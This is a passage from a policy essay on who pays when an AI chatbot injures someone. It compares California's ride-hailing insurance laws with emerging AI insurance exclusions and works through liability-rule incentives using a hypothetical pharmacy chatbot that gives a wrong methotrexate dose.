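The statute would still have left the Liu family at least $200,000 short on medical bills alone. Because three people were hurt in one accident, the primary policy would have paid at most $100,000 and the excess policy at most $200,000. If Muzaffar had accepted a ride request a minute earlier, $1,000,000 would have been available. The companies justified the difference by saying that a waiting driver, with no passenger in the car, poses less risk. That is a good reason to charge less for a $1,000,000 policy in Period 1 but a poor reason to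 lower the limit, because a pedestrian's injuries are just as expensive whether or not the driver has accepted a ride.

### Other states

Colorado passed its law a few months before California, and Uber's representative told California's senators that "Colorado has it right". Under Colorado's rule for Period 1, the company's cover applied only if the driver's personal insurer denied the claim. Kelly puts the required limits at $50,000, $100,000 and $30,000, whereas Milliman's *Ride sharing and insurance issues* describes them as the state's ordinary minimum for cars. On either account there was no excess cover, and an injured person might have to wait for the driver's insurer to refuse the claim before claiming on the company's cover.

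In March 2015 Uber and Lyft agreed on a model bill with four large car insurers (Allstate, Farmers, State Farm and USAA) and three insurers' associations, according to CapitolBeatOK's *UBER distributes proposed 'TNC' insurance*. The bill made ride-hailing cover primary in Period 1, when the driver has the app on but hasn't accepted a ride. The limits in that period were $50,000 per person injured, $100,000 per accident for injuries and $25,000 for property damage. Once the driver accepted a ride, the bill required $1,000,000 of cover. Most states passed similar laws within the next few years, though some set different limits. New York's 2017 law required $75,000, $150,000 and $25,000 in Period 1.

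| Rule in Period 1 | Most that the ride-hailing insurers pay towards the $180,000 injury | Cyclist is short by at least |
|---|---|---|
| California | $180,000 | $0 |
| New York | $75,000 | $105,000 |
| 2015 model bill | $50,000 | $130,000 |
| Colorado's 2014 rule, after the personal insurer refuses | $50,000 | $130,000 |

The model bill supports both sides of the argument over private bargaining. Companies with opposed interests reached a deal that clearly set out when each insurer's cover began and ended. But they needed legislatures to apply it to drivers and insurers who had not signed it. The deal also left out California's $200,000 of excess cover, as one would expect when no signatory represented the pedestrians and cyclists who bear unpaid losses.

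New insurance products mostly followed the law. In June 2014 the committee's staff knew of no policy for drivers that recognised ride-hailing. By the day the California law took effect, the state had approved products from two insurers, Farmers and Metromile, according to the California Department of Insurance's *New insurance rules for ride-share companies and drivers take effect today* (2015). Insurers could not price either policy until they knew when one ended and the other began.

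### Insurers begin to exclude generative AI

A business that injures a customer normally relies on its general liability policy, which covers bodily injury and property damage. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add a standard clause that excludes injuries caused by generative AI. The clause comes from Verisk, whose ISO unit drafts forms that much of the industry uses.

Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organisation RAND examined insurers' filings with state regulators, and Hinton (2026) summarises their findings in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*. ISO's standard forms appear in more than 80 percent of American property and casualty policies, but ISO's AI exclusion is optional, and RAND had no data on how many insurers use it.

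The insurer Berkley filed a far broader exclusion for its specialty policies. It excludes claims over a company's use or development of AI, its AI vendors, its staff training and what its executives tell investors about AI. The filing weakens the claim in Risk & Insurance's *Worried About AI Risk?* that only general liability insurers are adding AI exclusions and that policies for professionals and company directors have none.

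Most insurers have left their policies unchanged, neither including nor excluding AI, which RAND thinks keeps cover possible but makes disputes more likely. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) estimates that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI lies in such silent policies, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. AIUC sells AI insurance, so it benefits if businesses worry about this. But Abraham and Sharkey also think silent policies carry most of the risk today, although they, unlike AIUC, find that reassuring.

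California's car policies were similar in 2013, except that almost all of them had some kind of livery exclusion. In both cases, insurers wrote the policies before anybody thought of the new service, and the wording varies between insurers.

### Policies that cover AI expressly

Trout (2026), who now works at AIUC, points out in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that some insurers see the exclusions as a commercial opportunity. Their products differ so much that a business could easily buy one and still have no cover for a wrong dose.

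| Insurer | What the cover includes | Would it pay for the wrong dose? |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Poor model performance, invented answers, bias, privacy breaches, copyright claims and harmful content | Possibly, if the policy extends to bodily injury |
| AXA XL (added late 2024) | Poisoned training data, training on data without the right to use it, and breaches of the EU's AI Act | Probably not |
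| Coalition (added March 2024) | AI-related security failures and fraudulent payment instructions, including deepfakes | No |
| Armilla and AIUC | Separate policies written for AI | Depends on the policy |

RAND found no separate AI policies in the admitted market, where state regulators review policy forms and prices. A pharmacy can buy one outside that market, but usually without the protection of the state guarantee fund, which pays claims when an admitted insurer fails.

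A survey of 600 people who make insurance decisions for businesses suggests strong demand for generative AI cover. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) report the survey for the Geneva Association, an insurance industry research body. More than 90 percent of respondents were interested in such cover, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 percent more in premiums for it, according to Carrier Management (2025). They weren't committing to buy, however, so their answers may overstate demand. The risk they most often wanted to cover was cybersecurity, followed closely by liability to customers and suppliers.

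The insurance broker Gallagher reports that only 53 percent of business leaders in the insurance sector said insurance fully covered their clients' AI losses. They were judging their clients' cover, which is less direct than asking a business whether its own insurer had paid. Neither survey shows how many businesses have a gap, which would require comparing policies with claims.

Such claims are still scarce. In one database of generative AI lawsuits that RAND examined, 150 of 249 concerned copyright or how developers had trained their models. In a separate database of incidents, 599 of 713 involved misinformation or deepfakes. Courts have therefore had few chances to decide whether a general liability policy covers someone injured by a chatbot's answer.

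Researchers disagree about where this is heading. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that insurers are already regulating AI by withdrawing cover, and that for many businesses an uninsurable activity is effectively forbidden. It cites the Geneva Association's finding that generative AI fails three of the industry's nine tests of insurability and strains five more. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also finds today's cover inadequate, but expects policies with limits in the billions of dollars by 2030 if the industry coordinates. In ride-hailing, the industry coordinated only when legislatures were about to act.

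### The wrong dose between three documents

AXA XL and the security consultancy S-RM published a report in September 2026 with four examples of AI losses, including a faulty output that harms someone outside the company. According to *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026), the report does not name the policies that would pay in each case.

The methotrexate case shows why an insurer might hesitate to name one. Suppose the pharmacy has a $1,000,000 general liability policy, a $1,000,000 cyber policy and a contract that caps the model provider's liability at $60,000. A court orders the pharmacy to pay the patient $1,000,000 and assigns 60 percent of the fault to the provider.

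The general liability policy is the natural one to claim on, because the patient suffered a bodily injury. If the insurer has added the generative AI clause, it will refuse the claim and will not hire a lawyer. The cyber insurer will object that nobody broke into a computer system. The law firm Ropes & Gray, discussing the Air Canada chatbot, likewise says that an invented answer is not a cyber incident, and that coverage under any other policy often depends on old wording. Thomas Bentz, a lawyer quoted in IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, says the industry is still working out whether an injury caused by AI belongs under a general or a cyber policy.

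Technology errors and omissions policies cover mistakes in software and technical services. According to the law firm Buchalter (2026), they typically exclude bodily injury, and a company has to check whether its general liability policy covers such injuries. Here the general policy excludes AI, so neither policy covers an injury caused by AI. Each exclusion is sensible if the other insurer pays, just as Uber's position in 2013 was sensible if the driver's insurer paid.

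The cap again cuts the pharmacy's $600,000 claim against the provider to $60,000.

| The pharmacy's insurance | Insurers bear | Provider bears | Pharmacy bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| General policy does not mention AI, and the insurer pays | $940,000 | $60,000 | $0 |
| General policy excludes generative AI | $0 | $60,000 | $940,000 |
| General policy excludes generative AI, and a separate AI policy pays up to $500,000 for injuries | $500,000 | $60,000 | $440,000 |

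In the second row, the pharmacy also has to pay its own lawyers. If they cost $150,000, the wrong dose costs the pharmacy $1,090,000 in total, even though it had $2,000,000 of insurance and the provider was mostly at fault.

A small pharmacy with only $200,000 would run out of money. The patient could still sue the provider, because the cap does not limit claims by outsiders, but would have to prove that the model was defective or the provider careless. If the error came from the "qw" in the pharmacy's database, that claim may well fail. Even if the pharmacy handed over the provider's $60,000 along with its own money, the patient would then be at least $740,000 short, though no insurer had acted improperly.

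So the wording that can produce a gap already exists, although nobody has shown how often it does. Abraham and Sharkey may be right that insurers will eventually sell cover for most of these losses, but it is less certain that the businesses that most need it will buy it. Suppose a pharmacy faces a 1-in-200 chance each year of a $1,000,000 claim. An insurer must charge at least $5,000 a year to break even. But a pharmacy with $200,000 can lose only $200,000, so going uninsured costs it an average of $1,000 a year, and buying the policy looks like a bad deal. Its patients bear the other $4,000 a year on average. AB 2293 dealt with this problem by making the ride-hailing company carry the cover whenever the driver did not.

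## Whether overlapping cover is worth its cost: California's later insurance cut

AB 2293 required the ride-hailing companies to buy more insurance, and eleven years later they persuaded California that they were buying too much. Joint liability could lead to the same complaint about AI, because if any company in the chain can owe the patient the whole loss, each has a reason to insure all of it.

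People use "over-insurance" to mean either double coverage, where two policies cover the same loss, or a single policy with a limit far above the usual loss. A law that made the pharmacy alone carry $10,000,000 in cover, when wrong doses seldom cost more than $50,000, would cause the second kind.

Widespread double coverage would weaken the case for joint liability, because that rule encourages it. Excessive limits would weaken the case for letting lawmakers set the amount of compulsory insurance, including under a pay-first rule like Britain's. A legislature could easily set limits too high without encouraging double coverage, or the reverse.

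### The $1,000,000 that Uber already offered

The second California fight was about uninsured and underinsured motorist cover. Liability insurance pays the people whom the insured driver hurts, while this cover pays the people inside the insured car when another driver is at fault and has no insurance or too little. California requires insurers to offer both kinds to car owners, who may decline them. AB 2293 gave Uber and Lyft passengers $1,000,000 of this cover from the moment they got into the car until they got out.

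Nobody had much evidence for that figure. State Senator Christopher Cabaldon, who wrote the bill to cut it, told a hearing on 9 September 2025 that lawmakers had adopted it without any research, largely because Uber was offering that amount at the time, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Insurance* (2025). The staff analysis in the Assembly Committee on Insurance's *SB 371* (2025) describes the 2014 negotiations more favourably but also states that there was no data to show what the right limit was. Unfortunately, other companies may conclude that if they volunteer generous cover, the law may later require it.

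In 2017 California's insurance department and Public Utilities Commission reported that the average uninsured or underinsured motorist claim was significantly larger than the average death and injury claim under ordinary liability cover. They called the uninsured and underinsured motorist cover an essential part of ride-hailing insurance. Neither agency had published anything further on the subject by the time the companies asked for a cut.

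### The case for a lower limit

Uber and Lyft sponsored Cabaldon's bill, SB 371, and their main argument was about fares. Uber told legislators that government-required insurance made up about 45 percent of a typical fare in Los Angeles County and about a third elsewhere in the state. Those shares include all the required insurance, including the $1,000,000 of liability cover that the bill did not change, so the cut could remove only part of that cost.

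The companies also had a fair point about consistency. The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 371* (2025) found that the commission generally requires no uninsured motorist cover from the other hired-car services it regulates, except those that carry rail crews. A limousine passenger injured by an uninsured driver might therefore get nothing from the limousine's insurer, while an Uber passenger injured in the same way could claim up to $1,000,000.

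Their numbers came from a study that Uber and Lyft paid for, BRG's *Analysis of the Economic Effects of AB 2293 on California Stakeholders* (2025). BRG, a consultancy, compared claims in California with claims in Illinois, which has similar accident statistics and a much lower required limit. Both companies supplied their own claims data.

| | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Claims in which the injured person has a lawyer | Nearly 85% | 45% |
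| Average payout | Over $300,000 when the claim goes to litigation | $30,000 per claim |

BRG concluded that high limits attract lawyers and inflate claims. It also reported that 96 percent of California claims on personal car policies with a $100,000 limit settle for less than the limit. It estimated that halving insurance costs would increase rides by nearly 10 percent.

The payout comparison is weaker than it looks because the California figure covers only litigated claims, while the Illinois figure appears to cover all claims. A lower limit also reduces payouts however serious the injuries are, so small payments in Illinois could mean fewer inflated claims or more unpaid ones. The communications committee's staff also noted that the data came in quarterly totals from late 2020 to autumn 2022, when the pandemic had cut ridership and fatal crashes had risen, and that BRG did not explain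 whether it had checked the data independently. They still accepted that the analysis supported the companies' claim that the limit raised costs.

Most of the disagreement is about where the savings come from. Suppose that 96 of every 100 claims cost $30,000 and the other four cost $500,000, for a total of $4.88 million. Cutting the limit to $100,000 saves $1.6 million, or about a third, all of it from the four largest claims. If lawyers inflated those claims, the saving is real. If the injuries justified the amounts claimed, the cut only moves the cost elsewhere. The 96 percent figure doesn't resolve the disagreement, because it describes the ordinary claims that both sides agree a lower limit would cover.

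### The case against, and the law that passed

The insurance committee's staff argued that reducing the limits would shift losses rather than reduce them. They cited ride-hailing claims data showing that about 60 percent of claims would settle within $50,000 per person and $100,000 per crash, the limits the bill proposed at the time. For the other 40 percent, the excess would go unpaid or fall on somebody else, most often the passenger's own car insurer. That share is far larger than BRG's 4 percent, perhaps because ride-hailing injuries are worse or because a $1,000,000 limit had inflated the claims.

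The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent injured people and earn more from larger claims, told the committee that 17 percent of the state's drivers were uninsured and that hospitals and public health programmes would end up paying the bills. Advocate Magazine's *Uber and Lyft's other limitation on injured parties' rights to recover damages* adds that this cover matters because many serious ride-hailing injuries are the fault of outside drivers with little or no insurance.

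According to the California State Senate's *SB 371*, the bill at first kept the $1,000,000 requirement and only clarified who had to buy the cover. By the end of June 2025 it proposed $50,000 per person and $100,000 per incident, and the Assembly committees then asked for $100,000 and $300,000. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 371* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires $60,000 per person and $300,000 per incident while a passenger is in the car.

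The $300,000 per-incident limit does not help a passenger travelling alone, who can claim at most $60,000. Five people in one car would each have to claim that full amount to reach the limit.

Suppose an uninsured driver hits an Uber and causes a lone passenger $300,000 of injuries.

| Rule and passenger | Ride-hailing insurer pays | Passenger's own car insurer pays | Passenger is short by |
|---|---|---|---|
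| Before 2026 | $300,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Since January 2026, passenger has $100,000 of this cover on their own car | $60,000 | At most $100,000 | At least $140,000 |
| Since January 2026, passenger has no car policy | $60,000 | $0 | $240,000 |
| Limits that the Assembly committees wanted, passenger has no car policy | $100,000 | $0 | $200,000 |

Health insurance may pay some of the medical bills. People who don't own a car lose the most, and many of them use ride-hailing because they don't own one.

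The votes are weak evidence of the bill's merits. The Assembly passed it by 77 votes to 0, but the legislature had tied it to AB 1340, a bill that lets drivers unionise, as part of a single bargain. The California State Senate's *Governor Newsom, Pro Tem McGuire, Speaker Rivas Announce Support for Historic Legislation* presents the two bills as an agreement between labour and the companies. Injured passengers had nothing comparable to bargain with. Cabaldon told the September hearing that much of the union opposition fell away after the agreement, and no opponent testified that day.

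### What has happened since January 2026

In *Reforming Insurance in California, and the Future of Rideshare in the State*, Uber promised lower fares and a larger share of each fare for drivers. Its spokesperson later said riders were saving millions of dollars but gave no proof, CalMatters (2026) reported in June. Data from Gridwise, an app drivers use to track earnings, showed that average fares from January to April were about the same as a year earlier or slightly higher. In May they were $4.67 per mile, compared with $4.70 in May 2025.

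A three-cent drop in fares in one month out of five does not look like much of a gain for riders, but it does not prove that the companies kept the money, because fares might have risen without the insurance cut. The commission must publish average fares by 1 February 2027 for the six months before the change and the twelve months after it. It will publish only one industry-wide average for each period, with no comparison to a state that did not change its rules.

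The evidence on drivers' pay is no clearer. Tidmarsh (2026), in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*, reports Gridwise's finding that Los Angeles drivers have worked less and earned less overall since the driverless taxi company Waymo arrived. Any gain from cheaper insurance would be very difficult to separate from this decline.

On claims and unpaid injuries, there is no published evidence at all. SB 371 told the commission to include three figures for 2022 to 2024 in its annual report due by 1 February 2026:

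- the average number of crashes a year
- the share that led to uninsured or underinsured motorist claims
- the share that led to such claims above $100,000

In its *2025 Annual Report*, the California Public Utilities Commission provides none of them but promises the legislature updates on these claims during 2026. In October, San Francisco officials were still asking the commission to release information on collisions and assaults (Rosenfeld 2026, *SF Officials Call on State Agency to Release Uber, Lyft Assault Data*). The state's study of the new limits is due on 31 December 2030, and its register entry, *Report Section 918.3 of the Public Utilities Code* (State of California), shows nothing filed so far. Serious injury claims also take a long time to settle, so most passengers affected by the cut may not yet know how much compensation they will go without.

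There is now a dispute over the price of the insurance itself. Consumer Watchdog (2026), an advocacy group that had opposed the bill, argued in May that Uber appeared to be setting aside far too much for claims. According to CalMatters, the group found that a subsidiary called Aleka insures almost 95 percent of Uber's risk, and that Uber's insurance reserves doubled between 2023 and 2025 to $12.46 billion. Consumer Watchdog thought $4.5 billion to $5.4 billion would be enough. Uber replied that the group was presenting speculation as fact and that the reserves were an actuarial estimate.

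The actuary who helped the group had no access to Aleka's accounts, so the group's estimate of the excess is rough, and Uber may have good reasons for its reserves. But the ownership matters even if the reserves are right, because when Uber told legislators that insurance took 45 percent of a fare, much of that money was going to its own subsidiary at a price no outside insurer had set. Assemblymember David Alvarez, who sits on the insurance committee, said nobody had disclosed this to the committee before the vote.

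### Why this is weak evidence about joint liability

In 2025 the ride-hailing companies complained that their one policy was too big. None of the main arguments was about two companies insuring the same crash. The old law let the driver, the ride-hailing company or both supply the $1,000,000 in cover, but in practice the companies supplied it, and SB 371 then made the cover solely their obligation. The complaint was therefore about the second kind of over-insurance, and we can learn very little from it about the first.

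The cover did overlap to some extent, but with the passengers' own insurance. About 90 percent of personal car policies in California include uninsured motorist cover, so many passengers were already paying for protection they would rarely need in an Uber. One of the companies cited this in arguing for the cut, adding that passengers could also claim on their household's car insurance, health insurance or workers' compensation.

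Uber and Lyft also paid for BRG's later study of New York State, *Analysis of the Economic Effects of New York Statute VTL Article 44-B*. In it, Wazzan, Klenk and colleagues (2026) call the $1.25 million of cover that the state requires "partially duplicative", because other insurance already protects riders and drivers, and separately argue that it exceeds what most claims need. Even the duplication they describe is between a company's policy and the injured person's own insurance, and nobody bought either because of joint liability.

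California's rules would have hidden any effect of joint liability on duplicate buying anyway. Since 2015 they have released drivers' personal insurers from covering ride-hailing crashes and named the insurer that pays first, which removes most of the reason for two parties to insure the same loss. Testing for that effect would require an industry where any company can owe the full amount and no statute sets the order of payment. A layered AI service in a state with joint liability could meet those conditions.

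### Two insurers for one wrong dose

Suppose the pharmacy and the model provider in the methotrexate case each buy $1,000,000 of cover. If the chance of a $1,000,000 claim is still 1 in 200 each year, the expected loss is $5,000 a year, however many policies there are. If both insurers expect a court to put 60 percent of the fault on the provider, and each can recover from the other anything it pays beyond its client's share, the provider's insurer can charge $3,000 for expected losses and the pharmacy's insurer $2,000. The second policy then adds an insurer's overheads and profit but does not double the price.

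Overlapping cover could nearly double the total premium if neither insurer can predict whom the patient will sue, or whether a contract cap will block recovery from the other company. Each insurer might then price its policy as though it would pay the whole loss, and the two companies would pay $10,000 in premiums between them. Competition should eventually bring that total down, but insurers have seen very few AI injury claims to learn from.

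Legal costs are harder to avoid. When the patient sues both companies, each insurer hires its own lawyers and expert on how the chatbot works. Suppose each side spends $150,000 on its defence and another $50,000 on a later contribution suit. The total is $400,000, not including the patient's hospital bill.

A law could cut much of this by naming one insurer to pay first. Borrowing from California's wording, it might work as follows for the pharmacy chatbot:

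1. The pharmacy's policy is primary over any other that covers the wrong dose, and cannot exclude AI-generated advice.
2. Its insurer pays the patient without waiting for another insurer to refuse.
3. That insurer alone has the duty to defend, and it defends the provider and the hosting platform as well as the pharmacy.
4. The provider's policy is excess, so it pays only when the pharmacy's policy runs out or fails.
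5. The insurers divide the loss afterwards by arbitration, and no contract cap applies between them.

If the arbitration costs $30,000 in total, the legal bill falls from $400,000 to $180,000.

| | Each insurer defends its own company | One insurer defends everybody |
|---|---|---|
| Defending a $1,000,000 claim | $300,000 | $150,000 |
| Dividing that loss afterwards | $100,000 | $30,000 |
| Defending a $20,000 claim, with no argument over shares | $30,000 | $15,000 |

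With 1,000 pharmacies and five large claims a year, the saving is $1.1 million, or $1,100 per pharmacy, compared with an expected injury cost of $5,000 per pharmacy. The small claim may matter more in practice, because two defences cost more than the patient is asking for and one costs less.

These savings are probably an upper limit, because the pharmacy and the provider don't want the same defence. Each would like to blame the other. A provider with 500 business customers will also worry about the lasting effects of a finding that its model was defective, so it may pay for its own lawyer anyway. Putting off the argument over shares until arbitration reduces the conflict, since the joint lawyer only has to contest whether the patient has a valid claim and how much it is worth. Some conflict remains, and a provider would be right to want a say in any settlement that describes its model as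 faulty.

The rule could name the provider's insurer instead. That would require one primary policy rather than 500, but the provider's insurer would struggle to tell a dosage chatbot from a travel chatbot when setting the price. Either way, the other company's policy would remain as a useful backstop if the first insurer fails or the pharmacy has let its policy lapse. An excess policy should also cost much less than a second primary one, since it pays less often.

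Lawmakers would still have to choose the limit, and the typical loss is an even worse guide for AI than it was for cars. A crash hurts the people in and around a few vehicles, but one faulty model update could give 100 patients the wrong dose in the same week. If each patient's injuries cost $20,000, the total is $2 million. A policy with a limit of $1 million per incident would pay all of it if each wrong answer counts as a separate incident, but only half if the whole update counts as one. Lawmakers who set a compulsory limit would therefore need to define "incident".

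The first coverage limit would be a guess, as California's was in 2014. Copying the cover that the largest AI companies carry would repeat the problem Cabaldon complained about. A legislature could instead set a provisional limit, make insurers report from the first year the number and size of claims and how much of each loss went unpaid, and revise the limit on a fixed date. California had one study, in 2017, and cut the limit eight years later using numbers the companies had supplied.

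## Which layer takes more care when it must pay

A large enough insurance policy pays the methotrexate patient, but someone still has to spend money to prevent the next wrong dose. Since the 1970s, economists have studied how liability rules affect that spending. Steven Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (1987) is the standard treatment. William Landes and Richard Posner's *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors* (1980) and Lewis Kornhauser and Richard Revesz's *Sharing Damages Among Multiple Tortfeasors* (1989) cover accidents that several parties cause together, as a provider and a deployer can.

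The starting point is the total cost of accidents to everybody, victims included:

x + y + p(x, y)L

The provider spends x on care and the deployer spends y. L is the loss if an accident happens, and p(x, y) is the chance of an accident, which falls as either company spends more. The best combination of x and y minimizes the total cost, x + y + p(x, y)L. A good liability rule leads each company to choose its part of that combination while considering only its own costs.

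### Two safeguards for one chatbot

Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot has a 10 percent chance each year of causing a $1,000,000 injury. The provider could spend $30,000 on training the model further in dosing schedules, which would cut the chance by 5 percentage points. The pharmacy could spend $25,000 on a dose check backed by a pharmacist, which would cut it by 4 points. To keep the sums simple, suppose also that each safeguard works equally well with or without the other.

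| Safeguards in place | Spending on care | Chance of injury | Expected injury cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Provider's only | $30,000 | 5% | $50,000 | $80,000 |
| Pharmacy's only | $25,000 | 6% | $60,000 | $85,000 |
| Both | $55,000 | 1% | $10,000 | $65,000 |

Both safeguards are worth buying, since one prevents $50,000 of injuries for $30,000 and the other $40,000 for $25,000.

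Now suppose the law splits every loss equally between the two companies. The provider's $30,000 of training saves it only $25,000, because the pharmacy gets the other half of the benefit. The pharmacy's $25,000 check saves it only $20,000. Neither company buys its safeguard, so each expects to pay $50,000 a year. If both had bought them, the provider would expect to pay $35,000, including its safeguard, and the pharmacy $30,000. The equal split therefore leaves both companies and the patient worse off.

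Changing the percentages doesn't help much. The provider buys its safeguard only if it bears at least 60 percent of the loss, and the pharmacy installs its check only if it bears at least 62.5 percent. Those shares add up to more than 100 percent, so no fixed division of the loss leads both to act. If the provider bears the whole loss, it buys its safeguard but the pharmacy doesn't install the check, unless the provider pays it to do so, which is the kind of bargain Coase described.

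A rule based on fault does better. Suppose a company that skipped its safeguard bears the loss, and the two share it if both skipped. If the provider has done the training, a pharmacy without the check faces the whole remaining $50,000, which it can avoid by spending $25,000 on the check. If the pharmacy has the check, a provider without the training faces $60,000, which it can avoid by spending $30,000 on the training. Both companies therefore buy their safeguards.

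| Who bears the loss | Provider trains? | Pharmacy checks? | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company, half | No | No | $100,000 |
| Provider, all of it | Yes | No | $80,000 |
| Pharmacy, all of it | No | Yes | $85,000 |
| Whichever company skipped its safeguard | Yes | Yes | $65,000 |

How the two careless companies would share the loss hardly matters here, because under any split at least one of them saves money by becoming careful, and the other then faces the loss alone. Kornhauser and Revesz reached a similar result for negligence generally, provided that everyone can pay and courts set the standard of care correctly. Landes and Posner used similar reasoning to defend the old common-law rule against contribution between wrongdoers, arguing that if the negligence rule works, nobody is careless and there is no liability to share.

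The remaining 1 percent covers injuries that happen even when both companies are careful. Under ordinary negligence, the patient bears these losses. The law could shift them to the provider without weakening anyone's incentive to take care, because the provider would still expect to pay less in total if it trained the model ($40,000) than if it didn't ($60,000). A state could therefore let every patient collect without proving carelessness and still divide the loss between the companies by fault.

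### A deployer with $200,000

These results assume that a company ordered to pay can do so. Suppose the deployer is a single shop with $200,000 in assets. Even if it is liable for all the harm, it can't lose more than $200,000, so reducing the risk by 4 percentage points is worth only $8,000 to it. The check costs $25,000, so the shop skips it. Under full liability, the shop would need at least $625,000 in assets for the check to be worth its cost. Under the fault rule, with a careful provider, it would need $500,000.

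A nearly insolvent firm sometimes spends more on care than one would expect, because a court can no longer take money the firm has already spent. The economist Randolph Beard described this effect in 1990. For this shop, it adds $250 to the $8,000.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports strong evidence from environmental liability that judgment-proof companies behave this way, and that compulsory insurance can help. If the shop must carry $1,000,000 of cover, an insurer that monitors its customers would charge about $50,000 a year without the dose check and $10,000 with it. Spending $25,000 on the check would therefore save the shop $40,000 in premiums. But if the insurer charges every pharmacy the same premium, the shop loses even the $8,000 incentive it had before.

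Compulsory insurance might also lead a shop to drop its chatbot altogether. If the check and the premium come to $35,000 a year, the shop will keep the chatbot only if it earns more than that. Losing the chatbot would be a good result if it isn't worth its risks, but a bad one if customers have no other way to get their questions answered.

Joint liability instead gives the provider a reason to make sure the shop has the check. Suppose the provider is liable even if it wasn't careless, and must cover the $800,000 that the shop can't pay. If the provider has already trained the model, the shop's check would cut the provider's expected payments from $40,000 to $8,000. That $32,000 saving is more than the check costs, so the provider would gain by buying the check for the shop. It could also refuse to serve pharmacies that don't have one.

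Nguyen and colleagues want an exception of this kind for generative AI in states that otherwise use several liability. They expect it to push companies of all sizes to spend more on model safety and insurance, and they accept that deployment may slow. They note that Nevada already preserves joint liability for toxic spills. But their exception covers only negligent parties. A provider that had done its training would owe nothing for the shop's missing check, so the patient would still be $800,000 short and the provider would have no reason to step in.

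Kornhauser and Revesz's second article, published in 1990, examines insolvency and finds that neither joint nor several liability always leads to better care. Joint liability gives the solvent company more reason to be careful and to watch its partners, but a poor company may take less care if it expects a rich one to pay. The bankruptcy of Character Technologies, which left injury claims behind, suggests that AI companies with little to lose will not be rare.

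### Rules aimed at one layer

In the example above, each safeguard's effect is fixed. In two recent models, a provider and its customers react to each other, which changes some of the answers.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a minimum safety standard. A provider builds a general-purpose model to some level of safety, and a specialist firm then adapts it and may make it safer. Each company's cost is the square of the improvement it makes, so doubling an improvement quadruples its cost. A safer product earns more revenue, which the two companies share in proportions agreed beforehand.

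In the simplest version, each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, which the companies share equally. With no regulation, the provider takes the product to 0.25 and the specialist takes it to 0.50. If a regulator then requires the specialist, but not the provider, to reach 0.49, the provider stops spending on safety, even though the product was already safer than the rule requires. The specialist must now reach 0.49 by itself or leave the market, and it stays because it still makes a tiny profit. The provider's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, the specialist's falls from 0.1875 to about 0.005, and the product's safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

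A fall of 0.01 is small, but the effect grows with the provider's share of the revenue. If that share is fixed at 80 percent, a floor of 0.31 lowers safety from 0.50 to 0.31 under the same formulas. Laufer and colleagues prove that there is always a weak floor on the specialist that lowers safety when both companies share in the revenue and costs have this form.

Minimum safety standards for both companies can have the opposite effect. If the provider has to reach 0.5 and the finished product 1.0, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. The companies would not reach these levels voluntarily, because the specialist would gain by doing less on safety after the provider had spent its money. The provider and the pharmacy have much the same problem under the equal split.

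This model covers minimum standards, not liability, and it assumes that customers will pay more for a safer product, which patients won't do if they can't see the difference. Still, a negligence rule that applies only to deployers resembles a minimum standard, because a deployer that takes reasonable care owes nothing. The model therefore gives a reason to worry about any law that requires reasonable care from the pharmacy and nothing from the provider, particularly if the standard of care is low.

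*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds that, in its model, a minimum safety standard on either layer never backfires by lowering total safety, although a very strict one can drive companies out. One provider serves several firms. The provider decides how much to spend on safety and bargains with each firm over its fee, and then the firms invest in safety themselves and compete for customers. Accidents cost the firms money through damaged reputations or penalties, while the provider benefits from safety only because it can charge more for a safer model. Tsoy says the result differs from that of Laufer and colleagues partly because they use a simpler cost function and leave out competition among the downstream firms.

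In Tsoy's model, the provider may still spend too little on safety. Its training helps every customer at once, but the provider bargains with each separately and can't collect the full value. However, a provider with enough customers may spend so much that the customers need no safety work of their own.

Tsoy also considers making the provider liable. If the law moves part of the firms' existing liability to the provider, safety spending and profits stay the same, because the provider raises its fees by the amount of its new liability. If the law adds liability that nobody bore before, companies have a reason to spend more on preventing accidents, because each accident costs them more. But they also earn less, which shrinks the business and the reward for making it safer. Safety spending rises overall if it can prevent most of the newly covered accidents.

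The first result is a formal version of Coase's argument and holds only under Coase's conditions. In this part of the model, the provider and each firm bargain over the firm's safety spending as well as the fee. A hospital group might be able to do that, but a corner pharmacy on click-through terms cannot. The model also assumes that the firms are all alike and can pay what they owe, and it leaves out catastrophes. Neither paper tests its predictions on real companies. I put more weight on a point both papers make, that a provider whose safety work benefits many customers is likely to do too little of it unless something outside the market makes up the shortfall.

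### Negligence or strict liability

The fault rule came out best in the example because the court always knew who had skipped a safeguard. In practice, courts sometimes fail to identify the careless company. Suppose the pharmacy has installed its check, and the provider expects a court to find it at fault only 40 percent of the time if it skips the training. Skipping the training then has an expected cost of 40 percent of $60,000, or $24,000, which is less than the $30,000 cost of the training. The provider takes care only if it expects to be found at fault more than half the time, and the same is true of the pharmacy.

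Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence as the main rule for companies that develop general-purpose models, proposes borrowing a rule from product law. If a model does something close to an intentional wrong or a crime, or falls clearly short of the safe performance that people can legitimately expect, he argues that the injured person should be able to put the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. Telling a patient to take a weekly drug every day fits the second description fairly well. If this malfunction rule raised the provider's chance of losing from 40 to 70 percent, skipping the training would cost it $42,000, so it would train the model. If applied too broadly, the rule would also make careful providers liable and become strict liability in effect.

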